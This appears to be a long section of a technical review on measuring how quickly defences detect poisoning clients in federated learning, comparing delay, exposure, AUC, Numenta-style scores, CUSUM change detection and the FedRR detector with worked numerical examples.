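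*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) presents FedLAW, which does not permanently exclude any client. It learns the clients' weights together with the model, shifting weight towards clients whose updates help reduce the training error. In the paper's tests, the weights typically settled within 20 rounds, and malicious clients ended up with little or no weight. FedLAW raises no alarm, so measuring time-to-detection requires choosing a weight below which a client counts as detected.

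The measured delay can depend heavily on that threshold. Suppose a malicious client takes part in every round, starts with a normal weight and loses half of its weight each round. Its weight falls to 50% of normal after one round, below 10% after four and below 1% after seven, so the delay could be one, four or seven rounds. Its total influence is the same in each case, and its weights (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) add up to at most the equivalent of two full updates. For such defences, weighted exposure is a better measure than delay because it needs no threshold.

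Waiting for a weight of exactly zero does not solve the problem, because FedLAW limits how many clients can have a non-zero weight. If the operator sets the limit at 16 of 20 clients, at least four clients have zero weight in every round, even if all 20 are honest. A client with zero weight can also regain some later. The round after which a client's weight stays below the threshold permanently is not a valid alarm round either, because the server cannot identify it until training ends.

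### Rounds, participations, hours or exposure?

In the 13 rounds between the onset and the naming of the client, the client took part only twice more, in rounds 27 and 33. The number of participations shows how much evidence the detector needed. A detector that always needs two participations after the onset takes two rounds if the client takes part in every round, and 13 in the example. If the client's contributions are at least 561 rounds apart, as in Google's English keyboard run, it takes at least 1,122 rounds. Participations are therefore a better unit than rounds for comparing detectors tested with different sampling rates.

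Elapsed time may matter more to an operator than the number of rounds. Thirteen rounds take about four hours at the pace of Google's Japanese keyboard run, about 79 rounds a day, but nearly two weeks for a group of hospitals that runs one round a night.

Exposure can change while the delay stays the same. In the example, if a per-round filter had blocked the update from round 27, exposure would be one lower, but the detector would still have taken 13 rounds to identify the client.

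| Clock or count | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover to naming | 18 rounds | How long did the attacker control the client unnoticed? |
| Onset to general alarm | 7 rounds | How soon did the operator know that an attack was under way? |
| Onset to naming | 13 rounds, or 2 participations | How quickly did the detector identify the client? |
| Onset to exclusion | 14 rounds | How long could the client still contribute? |
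| Exposure | 2 or 3 updates | How much poison entered the model? |

Onset to naming is the most useful default for a client detector, as long as researchers also report exposure.

### How should researchers summarise several attackers?

When there are several attackers, each has its own detection delay. Suppose five malicious clients all start in round 1 and take part in every round, and the detector catches them after 3, 6, 13, 20 and 90 rounds. The mean delay is 26.4 rounds, which describes none of the five delays well.

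The first detection, after 3 rounds, is when the operator has proof of an attack and can start looking for accomplices. The median, 13 rounds, describes a typical attacker. Unlike the mean, it can still be calculated if the detector never catches the slowest one or two attackers, whose delays are then censored (known only to exceed the length of the run). The model stops receiving poison at the last detection, after 90 rounds. If the server drops each attacker's update in the round it catches that attacker, total exposure is 132 updates, 90 of them from the slowest attacker, so a detector with a low median can still let in a lot of poison.

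Sometimes the operator needs to catch only most of the attackers. If the server's averaging rule can cope with two malicious clients per round, the important moment in this example is the third detection, after 13 rounds. Researchers who use such a stopping point should state how many remaining attackers they consider safe, and why.

Subramanian and colleagues counted the "perfect" rounds, in which their filter rejected all the malicious updates and none of the honest ones. Under a backdoor attack called LGA, the filter rejected 92.27% of malicious updates overall, but only 9.39% of the rounds with active attackers were perfect. If time-to-detection were measured up to the first perfect round, it would often include a long period after the filter had blocked most of the malicious updates.

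Attackers may also start at different times. If a sixth client begins poisoning in round 200 and the detector catches it in round 210, the delay for that client is 10 rounds, but the whole attack has lasted 209. Researchers should calculate the median from individual delays, because these measure the detector's speed. They should count the first and last detections from the first poisoned update by any client, because those figures describe the whole attack.

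## Why do final accuracy and AUC not show how late detection came?

Researchers often judge a defence by the accuracy of the finished model and by AUC, which measures how well the defence's scores separate poisoned updates from honest ones. AUC does not measure when the defence caught an attacker, and final accuracy often barely depends on this timing, so a slow detector can match a fast one on both.

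### What AUC measures

Many detectors give every update a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more poisoned updates but also flags more honest ones. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (Carrasco, López and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to show this trade-off, the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC is the area under that curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned update scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

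Suppose a malicious client sends poisoned updates in rounds 20, 21 and 22, and the defence gives them suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Four updates from honest clients get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four honest scores, the 0.6 is higher than three and the 0.3 is higher than two. The poisoned update scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs of one poisoned and one honest update, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

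A second detector could give the same scores in the opposite order, with 0.3 in round 20 and 0.9 in round 22. The 12 pairs are the same, so the AUC is still 0.75. But if the threshold is 0.8, the first detector flags the client in round 20 and the second only in round 22.

The delay also depends on the threshold, which AUC leaves out. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let the second detector flag the client in round 21, but it would also flag the honest update that scored 0.7. At a threshold of 0.95, neither detector would ever flag the client. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes AUC among the measures that allow comparison without a threshold. That is convenient for comparing scoring methods, because the choice of threshold is often subjective. But an operator still has to choose a threshold before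 the detector's delay can be measured.

### Two detectors with the same AUC

The difference can be large. Suppose one client takes part in every round and sends 100 poisoned updates. Two detectors each flag 90 of them and no honest updates. One misses ten at random, while the other misses the first ten, which is realistic for a detector that needs several rounds of evidence before it can judge a client.

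Both detectors have a true positive rate of 0.90. If they score flagged updates as 1 and all others as 0, a poisoned update scores higher than an honest one 90% of the time and ties with it the other 10%. The AUC is then 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 for both.

| Measure | Misses ten at random | Misses the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
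| Poisoned updates let in, if the first flag removes the client | 0.11 on average | 10 |
| Poisoned updates let in, if a flag only blocks that update | 10 | 10 |

The 90 flagged updates leave 91 gaps in the sequence, including those before the first flag and after the last. Each of the ten misses is equally likely to fall in any gap, so an average of 10/91 updates get through before the first flag, which is the 0.11. If a flag removes the client, the second detector lets in about 90 times as much poison as the first.

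The last row describes a per-round filter. Both detectors let in ten updates, so here the true positive rate does give the exposure. Timing still affects the finished model, which here has less error with the detector that failed at the start. In the earlier simple model, with ten equally weighted updates per round and honest training correcting 10% of the error each round, ten early misses push the error up to 0.65, but almost none of it remains by round 100. Random misses leave an average error of about 0.10 at that point, because some of them happen near the end.

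### What final accuracy hides

Final accuracy reflects only the damage that remains when training stops. Suppose the second detector removes the client at its first flag, after letting in ten poisoned updates, and 90 rounds of honest training follow. If each round corrects 10% of the error, almost none remains, and final accuracy is about the same as if the detector had caught the client immediately. If each round corrects only 1%, about 40% of the error remains. Final accuracy shows a long delay only when the model recovers slowly or has little time left to recover.

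In the label-flipping experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, models recovered quickly and usually ended with about the same recall after an attack in the first 74 rounds as after no attack. Judged by final recall, a detector that needed all 74 rounds to stop the attackers would have looked about as good as one that stopped them immediately.

If the server restarts training after removing the attackers, the expected final accuracy is the same however late the alarm came. Suppose a run is meant to last 2,000 rounds. If the alarm comes in round 100, the clients train for 2,100 rounds in total, and if it comes in round 1,900, they train for 3,900. In both cases the finished model comes from 2,000 rounds without the removed clients.

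Final accuracy can hide late detection of a backdoor even if the model never recovers, because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean inputs. Measuring attack success at the end of training would reveal a lasting backdoor, but it can miss one that has already faded. For example, the fixed-trigger backdoor that Dao and colleagues tested on FEMNIST dropped below 50% success within about 50 rounds of the attack's end. If clients had been using the model during training, the final success rate would have understated their risk.

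Low final accuracy does not prove that detection was late. False positives can also lower accuracy, as they did with FLAME, which caught nearly every attacker but excluded many honest clients.

### Averaging detection results over all rounds

Some researchers report detection rates as well as final accuracy, but average them over the whole run. Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL, their filter that checks each client's model on artificial data, and reported detection accuracy, false positives and false negatives averaged over all rounds. They measured test accuracy and attack success on the final model. The SafeFL server ignores a flagged client only for that round, because a malicious client may not attack in every round and permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

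The MNIST tests of SafeFL ran for 1,000 rounds with 100 clients, 30 of which sent a poisoned update in every round. Against an attack that enlarges the malicious updates, one variant of SafeFL had a reported false negative rate of 6%, or about 1,800 of the 30,000 poisoned updates. The rate would be the same whether the filter missed an average of 1.8 updates per round throughout training or missed every poisoned update for the first 60 rounds and none afterwards.

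The true rate may be 7%, because the columns for false positives and false negatives appear to be swapped. According to the published error rates for another test, for example, FLDetector flagged every client, honest or malicious, yet its reported detection accuracy is 70%. With 30% of the clients malicious, flagging all of them would give an accuracy of 30%, while flagging none would give 70%.

SafeFL is also least prepared at the start. In the MNIST tests, the server spends the first 25 rounds collecting the global models from which it makes the artificial data. During those rounds, it groups the clients' models by similarity and keeps the largest group. If this grouping had failed completely, 750 poisoned updates would have entered the model, but the average false negative rate over 1,000 rounds would have risen by at most 2.5 percentage points. The results don't suggest that the grouping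 failed, but a separate false negative rate for the first 25 rounds would show whether it did.

### An experiment that measured both AUC and delay

Behfar and Mortier tested separate hypotheses about AUC and time-to-detection. Their method trains several copies of a model and looks for copies that drift apart. They predicted that it would have a higher AUC than other defences and would detect poisoning in fewer rounds.

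They simulated 100 clients on a single workstation and had them fine-tune a small language model for 20 rounds. Each client was available in 20%, 50% or 100% of rounds. The server trained three copies of the model with their method. They compared this method with no defence, with a trimmed mean combined with a check for unusually large updates, and with a simplified version of FLANDERS that measures how far recent updates lie from a typical one. The table gives the results for a backdoor attack at 20% availability.

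| Defence | AUC | Time-to-detection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing model copies | about 0.75 to 0.9 | close to zero |
| Simplified FLANDERS | starts fairly high, falls to about 0.55 | typically 1 to 3 rounds |
| Trimmed mean with size check | starts low, rises to 0.65–0.7 | slower than FLANDERS, and increasing |
| No defence | 0.5 | longest and most variable |

The new method ranked first on both AUC and time to detection. Of the next two, the trimmed mean ended with a higher AUC than FLANDERS but took longer to detect the attack. The likely reason is that FLANDERS separated the attackers better in the early rounds, when a quick alarm is still possible, and the trimmed mean did so only later. An average over the run or a final value would hide this difference in timing.

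The new method's AUC also changed with client availability, while its time-to-detection stayed close to zero throughout. The AUC settled at about 0.7 to 0.75 when clients were available half of the time and reached about 0.9 at full availability.

Results for different attacks point the same way. The AUC for a slow-drift attack, in which malicious clients push the model slightly in the same direction every round, was between 0.3 and 0.45. An AUC below 0.5 means that the scores ranked poisoned cases below honest ones more often than above them. Yet in the three-copy test mentioned earlier, slow drift, which had the worst AUC of the three attacks, was the only one that led the server to quarantine any models. This is weak evidence, because it happened in only one of three runs.

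Behfar and Mortier do not define when the delay starts or ends, which makes their delay figures hard to interpret. They also plot a delay for the system with no defence, which has no detector and so never raises an alarm. The delay τ − ν therefore has no value there, and the plotted figure must depend on a rule for runs without an alarm that they do not describe. Because they give no false positive rates alongside the delays, a delay close to zero could come from a fast method or from one that raises alarms very readily.

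The experiment was also small and artificial. The clients' training texts came from a pool of short, hand-written sentence openings, such as "Once upon a time," and malicious clients added one of three trigger phrases. Behfar and Mortier argue that this is enough because the detectors respond to the shape of the updates, not the meaning of the text. But honest clients with real messages would probably differ much more from one another, and such differences make attackers harder to detect.

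The comparison may also be unfair to FLANDERS. When a client missed a round, the simplified version repeated the client's last update, so at 20% availability roughly four fifths of its record would be copies. This fits the paper's theorem that detectors relying on each client's history fail when clients rarely take part, but it may be weak evidence of how the original FLANDERS would perform.

### Scores that reward early detection

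Researchers who detect anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings or server loads, have tried to include detection delay in a single score. The best-known attempt is the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which Lavin and Ahmad (2015) introduced in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. They argue that precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies found) are unsuitable for live monitoring because neither rewards early detection.

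The benchmark places a window around each known anomaly and counts only the first detection inside it. The reward for that detection is

reward = 2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

where y is the position in the window, from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. False alarms and missed windows cost points, with weights that depend on the application. The total is then rescaled so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

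In the main example, suppose the window starts at the onset and covers the client's 100 poisoned updates. An immediate alarm scores 0.987, and an alarm after ten updates scores 0.978. The scores are nearly equal, although the later alarm lets in about 90 times as much poison. An alarm halfway through the window still scores 0.85, and nearly half of the total drop in score comes in the last fifth of the window.

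That curve suits attacks that do their damage late, but poisoning often does its damage earlier. In the simple model with 10% correction per round, the error reaches almost two thirds of its maximum in the first ten rounds, when the reward barely changes.

*Precision and Recall for Time Series* (Tatbul, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found the same weakness by comparing predictions that covered the early part of each anomaly with matching predictions that covered the late part. The Numenta scores were close, at 0.67 for the early predictions and 0.63 for the late ones. The paper's own measure can give the most weight to points at the start of an anomaly, and with that setting the early predictions scored 0.42 and the late ones 0.11.

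In the main example, this weighting gives the first poisoned update a weight of 100, the second 99, down to 1 for the last. The detector that misses the first ten then has a recall of 0.81, while random misses give 0.90 on average. This difference is clearer than Numenta's, but still far smaller than the difference in exposure. The measure also assumes that the client keeps sending updates after the first flag. If the server removes the client, there are no later updates to detect.

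Critics have found other problems with the Numenta score:

- **Threshold.** Lavin and Ahmad let each detector use the threshold that gave it the highest score on the full dataset. Even a detector that produced random scores got 16.8 points this way. An operator has to set the threshold before knowing what the attack looks like.
- **False alarms.** Yang and colleagues point out that the penalty for a false alarm stops growing once it is far enough from an anomaly. Scattered false alarms then cost about the same as a cluster, although an operator may have to investigate each of them separately. They also found that the score resists inflation by random guessing poorly.
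- **Missed anomalies.** Carrasco and colleagues cite an analysis by Singh and Olinsky, which found that the score rewards avoiding false alarms too strongly and tolerates low recall.
- **Short alarms.** According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a detector almost never gains by flagging two points in a row, because only one correct detection per anomaly earns points while every false one costs them. This matters little for a defence that removes a client at the first flag.

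A simpler approach is to set a deadline. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports "Delay F1", an F1 score that counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within k steps. The paper sets k to 3, 7, 40 or 150, depending on the dataset. The second detector in the main example raises its alarm on the 11th update, so it would count as a miss with a deadline of 7 but score as well as an instant detector with a deadline of 40. Yang and colleagues note that the choice of k is subjective and makes results from different tasks hard to compare.

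A deadline can still be useful if it is based on the system rather than the dataset. For example, if a backdoor is known to need about 20 poisoned updates to take hold, an operator can measure the share of attackers caught before their 20th update. This deadline has to be counted in poisoned updates because the number of rounds an attacker needs to send them depends on how often the server picks that client.

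### What delay alone misses

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) checks 37 measures for nine properties that a good measure should have, such as giving better scores for earlier alarms and for fewer false ones. None of the measures has all nine. Precision, recall and other measures that judge each time step separately cannot reward earlier alarms, because they ignore the order of the steps. Average delay rewards earlier alarms, but it lacks the properties that require better scores for detecting more anomalies and for raising fewer false alarms.

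The first failure matters when some attackers escape. In the earlier example with five attackers, the detector caught them after 3, 6, 13, 20 and 90 rounds, a mean of 26.4. Suppose another detector catches the first four just as quickly but never catches the fifth. Its mean delay over the attackers it caught is 10.5 rounds, so it looks more than twice as fast, although it is strictly worse. Researchers can avoid this by reporting how many attackers the detector never caught and how long the run lasted.

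False alarms can make a useless detector look fast. Suppose every client takes part in every round and the server flags each one with probability one half. On average, an attacker would be flagged after one round, which is as fast as the simplified FLANDERS at its best in the table above. But the server would also flag 99.9% of the honest clients within ten rounds.

Wagner and colleagues propose a score called ALARM that combines these concerns. Its tolerance parameter sets how many false alarms one detected anomaly makes up for, with a default of two. A federated system would need its own value, because wrongly excluding one of four hospitals could remove a quarter of the model's data, whereas excluding one phone among millions would remove almost none. Until researchers agree on such a value, results are easier to compare when the delay, the share of attackers never caught, and the false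 alarm rate at the same threshold are reported separately. The false alarm rate is needed because lowering the threshold usually shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

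## How much delay does a limit on false alarms cost?

A server cannot safely remove clients at their first flag, even if false positives are rare. If a detector has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest client in each round, the chance that it flags that client at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

A stricter threshold prevents this but slows detection. Suppose the detector gives each client a suspicion score every round. Honest clients' scores follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning raises the average by a fixed amount, the shift. To flag an honest client only once in 1,000 rounds on average, the threshold has to be 3.09. If the shift is 3, a poisoned update exceeds that threshold 46% of the time, and the detector needs about two rounds. If the shift is 1, the chance is 1.8% per round and the average delay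 is 55 rounds. If it is 0.5, the delay is 208 rounds. (All the delays worked out in this section follow Lorden's convention of adding 1.)

This test is slow against weak attacks because it ignores all earlier rounds. As Bourazas explains in lecture slides on quality control, a method that accumulates evidence detects a small, persistent shift much faster.

### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. In each round, the detector measures how much better an attack explains the new score than honest behaviour does:

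evidence = log (probability of the score under attack / probability of the score if honest)

It then adds this evidence to the client's running total W, resets the total to zero if it has become negative, and raises an alarm if the total has reached a threshold h:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + evidence_t)

For the normal scores above, the evidence works out as μ × (score − μ/2), where μ is the shift that the detector is looking for. With a shift of 1, the detector simply subtracts 0.5 from each score. In this example, the attack begins in round 4:

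| Round | Score | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Evidence averages −0.5 per round for an honest client, whose total keeps falling back to zero, and +0.5 for an attacker, whose total climbs. Without the reset to zero, a client that had behaved honestly for 500 rounds would have a total of about −250, and an attacker who took it over could poison the model for about 500 rounds before the total returned to zero.

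### The delay formula

Statisticians had to decide how to express the limit on false alarms before looking for the fastest detector. *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (Shiryaev, 1963) minimised the average delay both for a given probability of a false alarm and for a given average time between false alarms. The optimal method tracks the probability that the change has already happened.

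Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) makes no assumption about how likely a change is at each moment. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, the detector must have an average run length to false alarm (ARL) of at least γ. The ARL is the average number of rounds before the detector raises an alarm when nobody is attacking. The best detector that meets this limit has the shortest worst-case delay. Under the same limit, Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) gives a rule whose worst-case delay, by Pollak's own definition, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible as the required ARL increases.

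Lorden's main result gives the delay of the best detector when the ARL is large:

delay ≈ log(ARL) / D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between attack and honest behaviour, the average evidence that one round provides during an attack. For normally distributed scores, it is μ²/2. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the same expression as a lower bound on any detector's delay when the ARL is large, and Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this bound.

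*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to language models that start to make things up. It explains that a detector whose ARL must be at least γ has to collect log γ units of evidence before it stops. Each round of the attack supplies D units on average, so the detector needs log γ / D rounds. A threshold of h = log γ is always high enough, because CUSUM's ARL is at least e^h (*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, 2015).

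For an ARL of 1,000, the threshold is log 1,000, or 6.9. An attack with a shift of 1 adds 0.5 units per round, so the delay is about 14 rounds, compared with 55 for the single-round test. Halving the shift to 0.5 reduces the gain to 0.125 units per round and roughly quadruples the delay to about 55 rounds, compared with 208 for the single-round test.

Making false alarms rarer adds much less delay. Raising the ARL tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, adds 2.3 units to the threshold, or about 5 extra rounds to detect a shift of 1 and 18 to detect a shift of 0.5.

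The formula overstates the delay at moderate ARLs. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give more precise expressions:

ARL ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D′

delay ≈ (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D

D′ is the divergence measured in the opposite direction, and it equals D in this example. For an ARL of 1,000 and a shift of 1, the threshold drops to 6.2 and the delay to about 10 rounds. For a shift of 0.5, the delay is about 31 rounds instead of 55. These expressions leave out how far the total jumps past the threshold in the last round. Ramtin and colleagues proved that the resulting error vanishes as the attack gets weaker.

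### Weak attacks can do more damage in total

Suppose the harm an attacker does each round is proportional to the shift. By the simple formula, a shift of 1 causes 14 units of harm before the alarm, and a shift of 0.5 causes 55 × 0.5, or about 28. The more precise expressions give 10 and 16 units, so the weaker attack still does more harm.

This assumes that honest training corrects none of the error. In the earlier model with ten equally weighted updates per round, if honest training corrects 1% of the error each round, a shift of 1 lasting 14 rounds produces an error of 1.3 by the time of the alarm, and a shift of 0.5 lasting 55 rounds produces an error of 2.1. If honest training corrects 10%, the errors are 0.77 and 0.50, so the stronger attack does more damage. Weak, prolonged attacks are therefore mainly a danger when the model recovers slowly, as it often does from backdoors.

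Ramtin and colleagues study an attacker who knows the required ARL and weakens the attack to suit it. For a fixed attack, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. But if the attacker makes D shrink in proportion to 1/ARL, the delay grows in proportion to the ARL, and the detector becomes almost useless. With an ARL of 1,000, for example, their formulas give an average delay of about 460 rounds for a shift of 0.045.

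Such a weak attack does little harm per round, so the attacker has to balance strength against time. With an ARL of 1,000, total harm peaks at about 24 units, from a shift of about 0.1 sustained for roughly 240 rounds. Ramtin and colleagues showed that this peak grows with the square root of the ARL if harm is proportional to the shift. Raising the ARL from 1,000 to 100,000 then increases the worst possible harm tenfold, to about 240 units, whereas the harm from an attack with a fixed shift of 1 only doubles. Making false alarms very rare therefore adds relatively little harm if the attacker does not adapt, but can add much more if the attacker does.

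The detector would probably do worse than these figures, which assume that it was built for the exact size of the shift. A CUSUM built for a shift of 1 subtracts 0.5 from every score, so an attacker whose scores average less than 0.5 lowers its total in a typical round. Only a chance run of high scores then triggers the alarm. An operator can build the detector for a smaller shift, but it will then take longer to catch strong attackers.

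### Monitoring many clients

The ARL of 1,000 in these examples applies to one client. If a server monitors 1,000 honest clients separately, each with an ARL of 1,000, it gets about one false alarm per round.

Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016) note in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* that CUSUM's time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high. The chance of a false alarm for a given client within T rounds is therefore about 1 − e^(−T/ARL), where ARL is the average number of rounds before a false alarm. If the ARL is 1,000 rounds, a server that removes clients at their first alarm would remove about 63% of the honest ones in a 1,000-round run.

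To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 rounds across all the clients, the server needs an ARL of about one million for each client. By the simple formula, the delay is then log(1,000,000)/D, which is 28 rounds for a shift of 1 and 111 for a shift of 0.5. These delays are twice as long as for a single client. Monitoring N clients instead of one adds log(N)/D rounds. In *On Discovering Disorder in a Manufacturing Process. I*, Shiryaev (1963) studied a version of this problem in which a target may appear in any one of N directions, and the average delay also depends on N and the average time between false alarms.

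The best ARL depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. *TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) assigns a cost to delay. Its server pays each client a reward every round, so it wastes one reward for each round a malicious client stays. The server also loses a fixed amount if the malicious client is still there at the end and gets the finished model.

A similar calculation can include false alarms. Suppose 1,000 honest clients and ten attackers train for 1,000 rounds, each attacker has a shift of 1, and wrongly removing an honest client costs as much as letting one attacker stay for ten rounds. The total cost, in rounds of one attacker's presence, is then:

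| ARL per client | Honest clients removed | Delay per attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 14 rounds | about 6,460 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 22 rounds | about 410 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 26 rounds | about 280 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.2 | 31 rounds | about 310 |

The best ARL is 500,000. Setting it ten times too high adds about 10% to the cost, while setting it ten times too low adds almost 50%. An operator who is unsure should therefore choose a higher ARL, unless the attackers are likely to adapt to it.

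A defence can also reduce the harm from false alarms. In the system of Su and colleagues, the server runs a lightweight check on selected clients over several rounds and updates the probability that each is malicious. When a probability crosses a threshold, the server pauses training, audits the suspects in detail, and removes only those that fail. Because the audit protects honest clients from removal, the server can act on weaker evidence. However, the suspects have to hand over records of their training so that the server can reproduce it, which gives up much of the privacy that federated learning offers.

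A large system can limit how many honest participants it excludes instead of how often it raises a false alarm. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) does this for networks without a central server, in which each participant decides which neighbours to trust. The operator chooses a number, and with high probability a participant excludes at most twice that many honest neighbours. This number must be large for the guarantee to hold, so the method suits networks in which each participant has many neighbours. The guarantee doesn't limit how long an attacker can go undetected.

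### FedRR: CUSUM for federated learning

CUSUM requires knowing the probability of each score when a client is honest. In federated learning this probability is unknown and changes as the model trains. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) shows how to control the ARL when part of the normal behaviour is unknown, but the method still assumes the scores come from a known family of distributions. Xie and colleagues argue that no convincing model of this kind exists for clients' updates.

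Their detector, FedRR, avoids the problem by comparing clients with one another. It works in five steps:

1. During a warm-up without attacks, the server collects every client's updates. It uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of their variation, for example 95% or 99%. This works because updates from honest training tend to lie close to a small subspace, even if the model has millions of parameters.
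2. In each later round, the server removes the part of each client's update that lies in this subspace and measures the length of what remains, called the residual. An update that did not come from normal training should have a large residual.
3. The server ranks the clients by residual, from 1 for the smallest to K for the largest, where K is the number of clients.
4. It converts each rank into a score that follows a normal curve when everyone is honest: Z = Φ⁻¹((rank − U)/K). Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and U is a random number between 0 and 1.
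5. It updates each client's running total, S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Z − d/2), where d is the shift that the detector is looking for. If the highest total exceeds a threshold H, the server raises an alarm and names that client.

For example, suppose five clients have residuals of 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 2.4 and 1.0. The fourth client's residual is the largest, so its rank is 5. If U is 0.5, its score is Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. With d = 0.5, the server adds 1.03 to its total.

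Using ranks allows the server to set the threshold H before training starts. If all the clients have similar data and nobody is attacking, every ordering of the clients is equally likely in every round, whatever the model looks like. The server can therefore simulate training without any real updates. It draws random orderings, records how many rounds pass before a total exceeds H, and averages over many runs. It then adjusts H until the average matches the ARL it wants.

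The table breaks down the MNIST results mentioned earlier, which come from tests with five clients, one of them malicious, and an ARL of 30. It shows the average delay in rounds for d = 0.5, with the standard deviation in brackets. The simpler detector ranks clients by the size of their updates and otherwise works the same way.

| Attack | FedRR | Update size only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on 0.4% of the client's examples | 4.7 (1.1) | 8.1 (4.2) |
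| Random noise added to the training images | 4.7 (1.9) | 8.1 (2.7) |
| Random noise added to the model's parameters | 4.3 (0.9) | 22.3 (3.7) |

Changing d to 0.4 or 0.6 made little difference. FedRR's advantage was greatest when the attacker added noise to the parameters, which barely changes the size of an update but pushes it out of the normal subspace.

These delays are close to the shortest FedRR could achieve. A client that ranks highest of five in every round has an average score of 1.40, which adds 1.15 to its total after the subtraction. The threshold for d = 0.5 was 3.28, so even the most blatant attacker would take almost three rounds to detect on average. Because FedRR uses only ranks, a huge residual counts no more than one slightly above the others. FedRR is therefore a poor defence against attacks that succeed in a single round.

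### Would FedRR work in real training?

Xie and colleagues chose a short ARL of 30 because the neural network took a long time to train. In a run of 2,000 rounds, it would mean about 67 false alarms if the detector restarted after each one. The ARL of a CUSUM grows roughly in proportion to e^h, and in FedRR h equals d × H. Raising the ARL a hundredfold, to 3,000, therefore raises H by log(100)/0.5, or about 9.2. Even for a client that always ranks highest, this adds at least 8 rounds to the delay, raising it from 4 or 5 rounds to 12 or more, which is still reasonably fast.

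A bigger problem is that FedRR's simulated threshold is correct only if honest clients have similar data. Otherwise, some orderings are more likely than others. An honest client with unusual data may rank highest in most rounds, and its total then climbs as an attacker's would. This is a realistic concern, because a few clients accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections in the filter tests of Subramanian and colleagues. Xie and colleagues describe the assumption of similar clients as a major limitation.

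The method also needs a warm-up period without attacks. If an attacker takes part from the start, the server may include the attacker's direction in the normal subspace, and later poisoned updates would leave only small residuals. FedRR also needs an update from every client in every round. Xie and colleagues suggest treating the ranks of absent clients as missing data but leave this for later work.

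Ranks also allow one client to influence the others' scores. A malicious client among five could return the global model unchanged in every round. Its update and residual would be zero, so it would always rank lowest, with an average score of −1.40. The scores of all five average zero, so the other four would average +0.35. This is more than the 0.25 that FedRR subtracts when d is 0.5, so the honest clients' totals would drift upwards until the server accused one of them. Xie and colleagues did not test this attack. Several attackers who sent similar poisoned updates would also share the top ranks. If two of the five clients were attackers and took turns ranking highest, each would average at most 0.97 instead of 1.40, so their totals would climb more slowly.

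Finally, the published algorithm keeps averaging every client's updates after an alarm, including the flagged client's. To limit exposure, the server would have to exclude that client, and a false alarm would then remove one of only five participants. The tests used only one small dataset and included attacks meant to damage overall performance but no backdoor attacks.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

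The test in *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* limits the probability of any false alarm during the whole run, for example to 5%, instead of setting an average time between false alarms. For a run of 500 rounds, a 5% limit is about as strict as an ARL of 9,750, if the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed.

The test monitors only the average of the clients' models. In each round it compares the average model up to that round with the average up to every earlier round, and gives more weight to comparisons that cover more rounds. A large difference suggests that an attack has changed the course of training. To set the threshold, the server simulates random paths that vary as honest training would, and takes the level that only 5% of them exceed.

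Unlike FedRR, this method allows clients to have different data, but it assumes strongly convex problems. The simulation also requires estimates of how much each client's training varies and of the curvature of the loss near the best model. The delays of 85 and 162 rounds mentioned earlier come from a test of this kind. They are much longer than FedRR's, but the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

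### What if the evidence comes from the clients?

In CUSUM, the server combines evidence that it trusts, but some defences rely on what clients report. Xie and colleagues describe a 2021 defence in which clients test the new global model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. A malicious client can then report false evidence.

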